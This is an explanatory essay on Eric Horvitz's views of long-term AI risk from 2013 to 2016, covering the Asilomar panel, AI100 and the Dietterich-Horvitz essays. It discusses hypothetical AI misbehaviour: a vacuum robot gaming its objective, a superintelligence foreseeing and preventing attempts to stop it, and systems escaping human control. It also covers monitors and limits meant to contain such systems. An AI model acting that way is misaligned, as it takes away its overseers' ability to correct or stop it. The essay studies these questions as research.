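# Eric Horvitz on AI's long-term risks, 2013 to 2016

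## From the 2009 Asilomar panel to the founding of AI100

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist with a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford University. He has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at Microsoft since 1993. From 2007 to 2009 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2014 he founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a programme at Stanford that commissions an expert report about every five years. During those years the question of whether people might one day lose control of intelligent machines moved from science fiction into public debate. Horvitz doubted this would happen but thought scientists ought to study it, and he put his own money into AI100, which included the question among its topics.

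Much of Horvitz's research asks how a machine should act when it has too little information. Microsoft, where he is now chief scientific officer, describes work on reasoning with probability and utility, on "bounded rationality" and on collaboration between people and AI. A system that reasons with probability and utility estimates how likely and how good or bad each outcome of each possible action is, then takes the action with the best expected result. Doing this exactly can demand more time and memory than any machine has, so models of bounded rationality deal with how far to reason before acting. The same method applies to collaboration, because asking a person is also an action. It takes up the person's attention, but is worthwhile when the machine's estimates are uncertain and a mistake would be serious. His theme as AAAI president was "AI in the Open World" (Horvitz, 2016, *One Hundred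 Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, slides). The open world is any setting where a system meets situations its designers did not foresee. Somebody with this training will tend to see a dangerous machine as an engineering problem, in which the machine acts on too little information, and most of the safety questions he later wrote for AI100 take that form.

Horvitz ran one Microsoft Research laboratory, at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, but press reports tended to inflate his post. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* called him the chief of Microsoft Research, and The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) called him its managing director. Horvitz and Wang (2012) reported in *Microsoft Research Redmond* that the lab's director, Peter Lee, was promoted at the end of 2012 and his two deputies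 became managing co-directors. By August 2014 Microsoft Research (2014) was calling Horvitz managing director of the Redmond lab, and he still had that title in April 2016, in Microsoft's *Eric Horvitz receives ACM AAAI Allen Newell Award* (2016). He did not take charge of all the company's research labs outside Asia until 2017, according to GeekWire.

In the debate he entered, a superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, so that ability rises very fast. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. These ideas are distinct, though writers often treat them as one. A reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is not necessarily a reason to doubt loss of control, because people could lose control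 of a system no cleverer than themselves if enough depended on it and nobody could switch it off. A superintelligence, in turn, might in principle stay obedient.

### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Horvitz convened the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Dietterich, later Horvitz's co-author on AI safety. After some months of email and telephone discussion, most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. (A separate conference, on principles for AI, met there in 2017.)

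The chairs liked that the meeting recalled 1975, when molecular biologists gathered at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) kept the comparison short in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report of that August. The biologists had suddenly gained a powerful new capability and met after a moratorium on their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

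The panel divided into three subgroups, whose leaders are listed in Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Milind Tambe's subgroup considered the shorter term and wanted more work on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and on smooth transfers of control between machine and person. It also warned of malicious software that might learn about its victims over a long period before acting in secret, though the chairs knew of no such case at the time. David Waltz's subgroup discussed the ethical and legal questions of who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and how people are affected by dealing with machines that appear to care about them.

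David McAllester's subgroup, "Pace, Concerns, Control", considered radical futures, from the "technological singularity" that Ray Kurzweil and others foresaw to the robot revolts of popular films. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup advised AI scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention back to nearer problems. Its members still agreed on the value of research into "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to keep surprises to a minimum. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, because this technical work would help in judging how likely and how dangerous each form was. If the panel lacked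 a good definition, it is hard to see how it could have judged an intelligence explosion improbable with much precision.

Nobody published the panel's reasoning, so readers could not check it. The interim report recommends sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort but does not give it. The chairs wrote that the panel had yet to issue its final report, and when Grosz and Horvitz presented the panel's findings in 2015 and 2016, they added no argument for the comfort. The comfort was also not unanimous. When a correspondent asked McAllester about the rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording but that he personally would not dismiss an "AI chain reaction" within the next few decades. Horvitz also expressed less certainty than the report. He told an interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve by itself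 into a 747, but he said this did not make the singularity ridiculous and that he had "mixed feelings" about it.

Later summaries of the panel emphasise disagreement, while the 2009 interim report describes overall scepticism. Grosz's slides list "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption and loss of control, and Horvitz's list differences over the rise of superintelligence. The slides and the report could both be accurate if most panelists were sceptical and a few dissented. Both sets of slides also attribute to the panel a warning about sudden jumps in machine learning, which is not in the interim report. That report covered only some of the findings, so the warning may well date from 2009, but Grosz and Horvitz could have stated it more strongly in hindsight.

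The closest thing to a published reason for comfort is the remark that AI was advancing gracefully, even slowly, so there was time. Selman himself soon gave grounds for doubting it. His undated slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, compare the panel's mood with that of "5 years later", which puts them in about 2014 or 2015. Selman recalled that in 2008–2009 researchers saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, and felt that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

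Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. For decades researchers had built methods for planning, search and reasoning that relied on some other system to describe the world, and none could. Even Stanley, the driverless car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'" in Selman's phrase. Once systems could see and hear, engineers could apply all those older methods to real surroundings. Selman added that the core ideas of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Few had predicted their success, and many researchers had abandoned them. He still saw large gaps, such as common sense. Given the statement that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, a machine could not reliably work out whether the ball or the table was Styrofoam.

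By the account of one of the panel's own chairs, the field's leading scientists had misjudged its speed over five years, and the expected pace of progress was the only reason for reassurance they had put in writing. Faster progress means the question of control will arise sooner, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about it. Still, their reassurance deserves less weight as expert testimony, particularly since they gave no argument for it. Selman thought AI techniques would be much harder to restrict than the biologists' experiments of 1975, which could be physically contained, because the same techniques also serve self-driving cars. He therefore thought it more promising to add safeguards to the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. The verification research that the panel had wanted in 2009 would also lead toward such safeguards.

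### How AI100 came about

Horvitz came away from the panel convinced that no single meeting could deal with its questions, as he explains in AI100's framing memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). He proposed a hundred-year programme to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. The public announcement came in December, when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were giving much darker warnings about AI.

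Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded the programme with a private gift. Horvitz describes it as endowed for as long as Stanford exists. He wanted a university to host the study because he thought that would be the most stable home for such a long project, and he chose Stanford for its strength in computer science and its neighbouring departments of law, medicine, philosophy, psychology and decision science. Russ Altman, the Stanford professor of bioengineering who helped to set up the programme, told Schaffhauser (2015), in *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years*, that nobody can say what AI will mean in 30 to 70 years, but "it's a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around".

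A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees AI100, sets the terms of each study and recruits a separate Study Panel of experts. The panel spends about a year writing the report. The committee then takes the findings to governments, industry and the public, and Stanford keeps an open archive. AI100 still follows the five-year cycle and announced its third report for 2026.

The seven members of the first Standing Committee were Horvitz, Altman, Barbara Grosz of Harvard (the chair), Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, Deirdre Mulligan and Yoav Shoham. Four of the seven (Horvitz, Grosz, Mackworth and Mitchell) had served on the Asilomar panel. Horvitz was also the donor and wrote the memo, which Grosz's slides call the "Donors' 'Framing Memo'". He neither chaired the committee nor sat on the first Study Panel, so his opinions were somewhat removed from the reports, though he was closer to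 the choice of questions.

Some of the founders also hoped to calm the debate. In the announcement carried in Future Timeline's *Scientists to begin 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2014), Grosz wanted to move discussion away from "the extremes", and Shoham complained of "uninformed and misguided perceptions". Horvitz was milder in a New York Times interview reproduced in *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!* He was not convinced by recent warnings that superintelligent machines were about to escape human control, but he said that the subject frightened people and that "even if the anxieties are unwarranted, they need to be addressed".

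### The framing memo

The memo lists eighteen topics as a sample for future committees to revise. The first ones are technical forecasting, the best opportunities for AI, and the reasons useful systems are so slow to reach hospitals and roads. The long middle part of the list covers privacy, democracy, law, ethics, economics, warfare and crime. Horvitz also asks how people and machines can share a task, how AI might compensate for weaknesses in human memory and judgement, and what AI can contribute to neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Only one topic is titled "loss of control", but the subject comes up in several others.

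Under "Safety and autonomy", Horvitz asks how engineers might specify and verify the safe behaviour of an autonomous system. To specify is to write down exactly what the system may and may not do. To verify is to prove that the program keeps to this for every input the specification covers. He names logical theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as the tools. His own lab already had some of these. In 2012 it had released the source code of Z3, an automated theorem prover, and Microsoft was using the lab's code-verification tools on a version of Windows. But a proof about a program holds only under the assumptions someone has written into it, and a car or a surgical robot in the open world will meet cases outside them. Horvitz therefore also asks whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act, and turn to a person for help. This applies his research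 on uncertainty and collaboration to safety. He notes that progress on these engineering problems would also bear on fears of losing control, the most speculative worry in the memo.

That answer has a limit that the memo does not discuss. A system that asks for help when it is unsure is safe only to the extent that it can tell when it is unsure and has some reason to seek help. The approach offers no protection if the system is confident but wrong about what people want.

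"Loss of control of AI systems" is the topic closest to the public argument. Horvitz describes the fear as more than a century old and distinguishes a "slow, insidious course of refinement" from a faster evolution towards a singularity. He then asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what research would help. In 2009 the panel had advised scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were improbable. Five years later Horvitz made a real change by treating their possibility as an open question, at least for the purposes of a research agenda.

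Horvitz gives two reasons for the research. It might show that the feared outcomes cannot happen, or it might find measures and policies that make them less likely. Either result would be useful, so sceptics and worriers could both support the same study, which is probably the memo's chief merit as a founding document. However, Horvitz describes the benefit of either result as reduced anxiety. He leaves out the possibility that research might find a real danger and no remedy, in which case an honest study would make people more anxious. It would also be hard to show that the feared outcomes cannot happen. Engineers can prove things about an existing program, but a proof that no future system could escape control would have to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet.

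Horvitz returns to anxiety under "Communication, understanding, and outreach", this time as a harm in itself. He asks how fear of losing control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or even shut down research that would benefit humanity. Elsewhere in the memo, he argues that machine learning could already improve healthcare and that its slow adoption means "unnecessary deaths and costs". Grosz later gave examples, including avoidable hospital errors, the prediction of infections and alerts for distracted drivers. Horvitz writes that the losses from delay will probably continue to outweigh the concerns that some people have voiced about AI.

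In the terms of Horvitz's own field, this verdict compares expected harms. The harm from delay is nearly certain and recurs every year. If loss of control is among the concerns, the harm on the other side has an unknown probability *p* and a very large size *L*, and delay is worse only if its harm exceeds *p* times *L*. Horvitz gives no figure for any of these. Someone who counts the whole human future in *L* will reach the opposite verdict even when *p* is small, while someone who thinks *p* is practically zero will agree with him, so the disagreement is mostly about numbers that neither side had. The memo's proposals do not depend on the verdict, because studying how people might lose control of AI does not keep a working diagnostic system out of a hospital, and Horvitz was proposing to fund research on both problems. The communication topic omits the opposite worry, that unfounded comfort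 might let unsafe systems into use, although his question about "the multiple risks of poor understanding" leaves room for it.

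## January 2015: the prize, the BBC report and the essay with Dietterich

The warnings that Horvitz answered in January 2015 came from people outside AI research. On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. Kedmey (2014) wrote in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* that Musk spoke "with unusual force". Musk compared developing AI to stories in which a man summons a demon and trusts his pentagram and holy water to control it, which he said "didn't work out".

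Stephen Hawking's warning followed on 2 December, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The interviewer had asked about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI. Hawking found such primitive AI very useful but feared a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people, who evolve slowly, could not compete. He was describing an intelligence explosion that ends in loss of control. Musk's warning about the demon does not depend on such an explosion. Musk argued that people who feel sure of their safeguards may be wrong, which also applies to anyone who answers Hawking by promising to be careful.

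Horvitz had already responded to Musk's concerns in 2014. That June, Musk told CNBC that he was investing in an AI company to keep an eye on a field with a potentially "dangerous outcome". Etopia News (2014), a small news blog, asked AAAI for comment. Horvitz replied on its behalf that he was optimistic, but that scientists should study what might go wrong and develop "proactive measures that can help guarantee good outcomes". He repeated most of this in January 2015 and added a forecast.

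### The open letter

On 11 January, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced a letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on the risks of new technology. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported over 70 signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to the magazine's list of the earliest signatories, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed first, followed by Tom Dietterich (then AAAI's president), Horvitz and Selman. Musk and Hawking appear further down.

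The letter's wording was mild enough for all the signatories to accept. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and credited the Asilomar panel as one of the efforts behind the idea. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or human extinction.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the paper attached to the letter, deals with the long term more directly. It argues that if there is more than a negligible chance that researchers will build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future, a modest investment in safety research is justified now, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It also warns against confident dismissals, citing Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard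 came up with the nuclear chain reaction.

Horvitz's signature shows that he wanted the research. It is weak evidence of how likely he thought a loss of control was, because even someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely can accept the insurance argument.

### The essay with Dietterich

The essay appeared during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, Texas. On 26 January the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, published the opening of Dietterich and Horvitz's *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Dietterich and Horvitz began with uses of AI that readers already relied on, such as route planning, speech recognition and hospital software that identifies patients at highest risk of complications. They then turned to fears of "superintelligent" systems, noting that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties".

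A user of the forum LessWrong copied the essay's central passages into a thread now called *(misleading title removed)*. In them, Dietterich and Horvitz name three kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, and systems that carry out an instruction too literally, which they call the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. They treat an out-of-control superintelligence as an example of the last kind, in which people "failed to correctly instruct the AI algorithm". The press picked up their line that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", but in the next sentence they admit that a great deal of work remains.

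Dietterich and Horvitz end the essay by saying that people must not put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without "a high degree of assurance that they will behave safely and properly". Taken literally, this rule would have kept a superintelligence away from anything dangerous, because nobody in 2015 could have given such an assurance about one. If everybody obeyed the rule, most doomsday scenarios would indeed remain fiction. But in this passage they don't say who decides how much assurance is enough, or what happens to a company that goes ahead without it. The rule also covers only systems that somebody deliberately puts in charge, whereas part of the fear about superintelligence is that it might gain control nobody gave it.

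### The prize and the BBC report

The Feigenbaum Prize is an AAAI award for outstanding advances in AI research. Horvitz received it for models of "perception, reflection and action" and for their use in urgent decisions, traffic and healthcare. Microsoft published his written reflections on the prize, with a link to a video interview. The BBC reported on the video on 28 January in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

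According to the BBC, Horvitz made his comments in the video. ITPro and HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* also attribute his words on losing control to the video. His remarks on competition between companies, and his statement that AI took up "over a quarter of all attention and resources" at his lab, are not in the written reflections, so they probably come from the video too. The privacy passage seems to draw on both, since the phrase "weaving together" is in the written text but the figures the BBC quotes are not.

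The BBC's page also carried a clip of Horvitz talking to its reporter Leo Kelion. The footage was almost certainly a year old, since a clip with the same caption accompanies the BBC's *Artificial intelligence*, an early 2014 story about voice assistants. There is no sign that the January quotations came from the clip, though a reader could easily mistake it for an interview about the prize.

The headline changed as well. On the day the story appeared, Prowse (2015) shared it on Twitter under the headline "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". The later headline, about "out of control AI", is more specific but further from what Horvitz said. It suggests that AI could escape control and still do no harm, while Horvitz predicted that people would keep control. In the remarks the BBC quotes, he does not say what would happen if they failed.

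The claim about consciousness has the weakest support. The BBC reported that Horvitz thought AI systems "could achieve consciousness" but did not quote him saying so, and ITPro overstated the BBC's report by writing that he believed machines *will* reach human-level consciousness. In his written reflections, Horvitz wondered how experience can arise from networks of neurons and said that science did not yet clearly understand the machinery of the mind. A year earlier he had told the BBC that "for many years to come there probably won't be anybody home" in a machine with a convincing personality. He may well have said in the video that machine consciousness was possible, which would be consistent with his other statements.

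Consciousness matters little to the argument over control, since a system could resist correction without feeling anything, but the press kept linking the two. In its January report, the BBC said Hawking had warned of "conscious machines", though it had quoted him in December on machines that redesign themselves.

The BBC wrote that Horvitz "did, however, acknowledge one concern", which was privacy, but his written reflections also covered the safety of cars and surgical robots, new forms of malware, and the legal, ethical, economic and psychological effects of AI. He supported his optimism about privacy with a mechanism and a number that critics could dispute, but gave neither for his forecast about losing control. Machine learning can infer a good deal about people by combining harmless-looking data such as tweets. The same methods, however, can work out which information a service needs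 most and limit the intrusion on each user. A user might then face a one in 10,000 chance that anyone ever looks at one of their queries. With 100 million users, that still means about 10,000 people.

### The forecast and its condition

In the video, Horvitz mentioned the worry that people might lose control of some intelligent machines in the long run, then said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He said that people would be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems" and would eventually get "incredible benefits" from them.

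The remark can be read in two ways. Horvitz may have thought that AI by its nature would not escape control, and that the care people take is a bonus. Or he may have thought that people will keep control because they take care. The word "fundamentally" favours the first reading, as does the essay's line about science fiction. The word "proactive" favours the second, because he had used it in June 2014 for measures that help to guarantee good outcomes, and in the written reflections he asked the field to "be proactive with focused research". The second reading seems likelier. It would be odd to pay for research on a danger he thought could not arise, and this reading fits everything else he was doing that winter, including the signature and the money for AI100.

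On that reading, the forecast assumes both that people will be proactive and that their efforts will be enough to keep control. Let *q* be the probability that people are proactive, *a* the chance of losing control if they are, and *b* the chance if they are not. The overall risk is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 90%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%. The risk is about 3%, and roughly two thirds of it comes from the 10% chance that people are not proactive. Even a confident optimist therefore has good reason to worry about whether people will take enough care. The forecast could also make itself less likely to come true, if people who hear that they will keep control see less need to work for it.

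Horvitz gave no reason to expect companies to be careful, and another of his remarks gives some reason to doubt it. He called AI "the next if not last enduring competitive battlefield among major IT companies", and expected the contest between Cortana, Siri and Google Now to increase research and investment. Competing companies have a motive to release systems early. They also have a motive to avoid scandals, and a richer field can afford more safety research, so competition could make them more or less careful. In the remarks the BBC quoted, he did not explain how the same companies would combine restraint with rivalry.

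Horvitz asked for more in his written reflections than in the video. He wanted assurance that systems in high-stakes areas "will behave safely and in accordance with our goals", even in situations nobody foresaw. He was optimistic that verification, strong software engineering and research on AI safety could meet this need, but added that there was "much work to be done".

The paper attached to the open letter shows how much Horvitz was asking for. Russell and colleagues explained that a proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". As with the framing memo's proposals, an unforeseen situation can make φ false, and then the proof no longer applies. The requirement ψ can also be wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can do so by emptying its container and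 cleaning up the same dirt again and again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can show that ψ captures what people want, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. Horvitz wanted behaviour that fits human goals and safety in unforeseen situations, and verification is weakest on those two points. He also listed other kinds of research, but in January 2015 his optimism about them rested on work that researchers had yet to do.

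### Reception

The BBC, ITPro and HuffPost UK all printed Horvitz's words about being proactive, but none of their headlines suggested that his prediction was conditional. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’*, a story from the Guardian's news service, joined the prediction about control to the "incredible benefits" and left out the sentence between them about being proactive. It did quote the written reflections on the need to "remain vigilant". ITPro and HuffPost UK contrasted Horvitz with Hawking and Musk and noted that those two had signed the open letter, but neither outlet mentioned that Horvitz had signed it before them.

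Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, soon said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. HuffPost UK presented this as a quarrel between Gates, who saw AI as a threat, and "Microsoft", which did not. The Week's *Bill Gates* said Horvitz had denied that AI presented "any great risks", a much broader claim than Horvitz had actually made.

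Their actual disagreement was narrower, since their statements could both be true. Gates called superintelligence a concern but did not predict that people would lose control of it. Horvitz predicted that people would keep control, but he was also paying for a study of the question. The two men probably differed in how worried they were, but Horvitz was hardly one of the unconcerned people who puzzled Gates.

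By March the remark had become a stock quotation. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, listed Horvitz among five people who thought the worries were overblown. Another, Jeff Hawkins, founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said that there would be no intelligence explosion and that "there is no existential threat". He based this on the technology, claiming that machines built on the principles of the brain's neocortex would not develop uncontrollable intentions. Horvitz's remark, which Sherman quoted with its sentence about being proactive, depends instead on how people behave.

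The LessWrong thread contains the most substantial criticism. Its author argued that Dietterich and Horvitz played down the problem by calling it "not a new problem", and then proposed remedies far beyond the state of the art. They wanted a system to judge what most people would find reasonable and to notice when it had misunderstood its task, and the author said AI was notoriously bad at both. More importantly, the author said, they had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control "qualitatively harder". The author suspected that they did not believe in superintelligence at all and instead imagined an endless series of slightly better Siris and Cortanas.

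A commenter called jsteinhardt objected that the post was misleading. The post's author had stopped quoting mid-paragraph, right after the science-fiction line, and so had left out the admission that much work remained and the demand for assurance. The author defended the quotation as accurate but added the missing passages and took down the title. Another commenter took the essay as a message to the public not to panic, because researchers were working on safety and needed more funding. The author replied that the researchers did not have the problem under control, and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence.

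The complaint about selective quotation was fair, since the cut made a call for safety research look like a dismissal. But the restored passages don't answer the main objection, because they name the same three risks and add nothing about how control would change if a system were cleverer than its supervisors. People can stop a car that misunderstands an instruction, but a much more capable system might foresee the attempt and prevent it. Asking people for guidance is then a safeguard only if the system still accepts their answer.

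The author's guess about disbelief was wrong, at least for Dietterich. *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich, 2015) set out what such an explosion would take. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover structures that make hard computing problems easier, and use them to design new hardware and algorithms. It would then have to give its new designs the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich knew of no system that had taken this last step, but wrote that with enough repetition "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He proposed limiting the resources that new designs receive, which he considered easy because engineers do it whenever they test a device. He dismissed the worry that a devious system might talk people out of the limits, calling it great science fiction.

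Dietterich's remedy, like Horvitz's forecast, relies too much on people choosing restraint. Engineers can easily keep limits on a prototype when nobody gains much by lifting them, but a system that kept producing valuable discoveries would give its owners a strong reason to loosen them, even if it did nothing devious. Microsoft reported that when the two men revised their essay that October, they asked computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be very small and far off.

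## Horvitz's fuller argument, October 2015 to the end of 2016

The revised essay, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), came out in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. Dietterich and Horvitz were still optimistic about the uses of AI, but they gave more space to what might go wrong. They described steady progress on separate "wedges" of intelligence, such as vision and planning, but "surprisingly little progress" towards the general intelligence that people imagine when they hear about AI. They discussed the long-term fears first, then five nearer risks that they considered more important.

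### The five risks

The first risk is programming errors. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI developers to test their software as carefully as the makers of autopilots and spacecraft do. Machine learning makes this harder because the system's behaviour comes from data, not from rules an engineer wrote. Unexpected inputs are another problem. As a remedy, they proposed a second process that watches the system, compares its actions with the designer's core intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm. Such a monitor can catch only departures from intentions that someone has specified in it.

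Dietterich and Horvitz also discuss cyberattacks, in which an attacker could change how an AI system behaves by tampering with its training data or with the numbers that represent its preferences and trade-offs. The same kind of monitor might detect abnormal behaviour inside the system, and machine learning could help to recognise malware. They say people must be confident that AI can survive a large-scale attack before it controls high-stakes decisions.

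Another risk arises when people and machines share control. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents, such as China Airlines Flight 006, in which pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood the situation. A person who has not been paying close attention doesn't know in detail what is happening and may make bad decisions. Dietterich and Horvitz proposed that the machine predict when it will need a person and supply the critical information in time, though this works only for difficulties the machine can predict.

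They wrote less about economic effects, but they thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages. They saw the remedy as economic policy that would share the gains broadly, and they left that policy to other disciplines.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem is the one closest to the debate about superintelligence. It is named after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In Dietterich and Horvitz's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" Even if the software has no bugs and nobody has attacked it, a planner whose only goal is to minimise travel time will choose 125 mph over 60 mph, because that goal does not include the safety of pedestrians and other drivers.

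An engineer could add a penalty for danger, but would then have to decide how many minutes a given risk is worth, and set similar trade-offs for the law, the passenger's comfort and everything else that matters. The system would ignore anything the engineer left out. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the system to reason about what the passenger intends, judge whether most people would find the behaviour "normal" or "reasonable", know when to stop and "ask for directions", and always remain open to feedback. The car would then conclude that the passenger wants the fastest safe and legal route. If the passenger is having a heart attack, that usual answer may be wrong, and asking the passenger would help.

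The remedy suits driving because people share strong expectations about it. They have far weaker expectations about a new molecule or an unfamiliar trading strategy. Asking a person also helps less in those cases, since that person has to understand the plan well enough to object.

### What changed after January

Dietterich and Horvitz dropped the line about science fiction and asked for deeper study of whether superintelligence "or other pathways" could lead to "even temporary losses of control". If the study found a significant risk, the field would have to develop and adopt safety practices against it.

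Dietterich and Horvitz also made smaller changes in the same direction. In the January version, which *(misleading title removed)* quotes, the car drove at 300 mph and ran over pedestrians, and they traced "all of these examples", including superintelligence, to faulty instructions. In the October version, the car drives at a speed some real cars can reach, and only "many" of the superintelligence scenarios are variations on the theme of faulty instructions. The new wording leaves room for a loss of control that better instructions would not prevent. They also cut a sentence from the January version saying that new technologies naturally generate anxieties.

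Their estimate of the risk may not have changed. They wanted the research done even for risks judged "very small and far in the future", and gave no probability or date. They may have been answering critics, or writing for readers who could do the research themselves. Either way, the word "temporary" widened the subject to include a system that escapes control for an hour and does serious damage, whether or not it threatens humanity.

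### The complexity argument

Dietterich and Horvitz gave one technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. They wrote that one "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work, and they did not develop the argument further.

Computational complexity is the study of how much work a problem takes as it grows. Suppose a planner must make *n* yes-or-no decisions and has no better method than trying every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each added decision doubles the work. If the planner can manage 50 decisions in a day, a computer a thousand times faster can manage about 60, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A computer a million times faster can manage about 70. For many problems in learning and reasoning, the known exact methods slow down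 in roughly this way in the worst case. A machine that made itself a thousand times faster could solve only slightly larger problems of this kind. If designing its successor is one of them, the chain reaction of self-improvement would soon stop.

That calculation assumes that the machine needs exact answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route, and methods that find a good enough one can handle thousands of stops. Horvitz recalls in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that he had worked on this kind of compromise, under the name "bounded rationality", since his doctorate.

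A better method can also achieve far more than a faster machine. If a new algorithm made the work grow by a factor of 1.5 with each added decision instead of 2, the original computer could manage about 85 decisions, which is 35 more than before, compared with the ten added by the thousandfold speed-up. A system that redesigns itself might look for such improvements. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed for something like this when they added that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". A few such jumps might put a system beyond its supervisors, even without an intelligence explosion.

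People face the same limits. No person can search every line of play in chess. The computer Deep Blue couldn't either, but it still beat the world champion. We can infer little from a limit on all computation about how far below it human ability lies.

Whether exponentially harder problems would slow progress also depends on how quickly the machines' research speed grows. Suppose that getting from level *n* to the next level takes 2ⁿ units of research, and that a system at level *n* does research at speed *gⁿ*. The step then takes a time of (2/*g*)ⁿ. If *g* is 1.5, each step takes a third longer than the one before, and progress slows down. If *g* is 2.5, each step takes a fifth less time, and without physical limits the whole endless series would be over in five times the length of its first step. The work doubles at every level in both cases, so Dietterich and Horvitz would have needed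 to show not only that the problems get exponentially harder, but also that the machines' research speed grows more slowly than the difficulty. They gave no estimate of that.

In a video that accompanied the article in Communications of the ACM, Dietterich said he saw no reason to expect a threshold at which intelligence takes off, and joked about piling up enough AI "smartonium". The narrator attributes this dismissal to both Dietterich and Horvitz, but Horvitz does not speak in the video. The model has a threshold, at *g* = 2, but whether real research has one would have to be measured.

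Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, based their doubts on the technology of the time. They wrote that recent advances had mostly come from training on large amounts of labelled data for narrow tasks, and that none of the algorithms improved itself in a loop. They concluded that the case for existential risk rested largely on "mere logical possibility". Their claim was easier to check than the complexity argument, and it has become outdated faster.

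In 2026 Horvitz and Robert West of EPFL, the Swiss technical university, wrote that AI systems were now designing and refining other AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. If so, part of the loop exists. But that alone doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later, and so whether progress would be explosive or steady.

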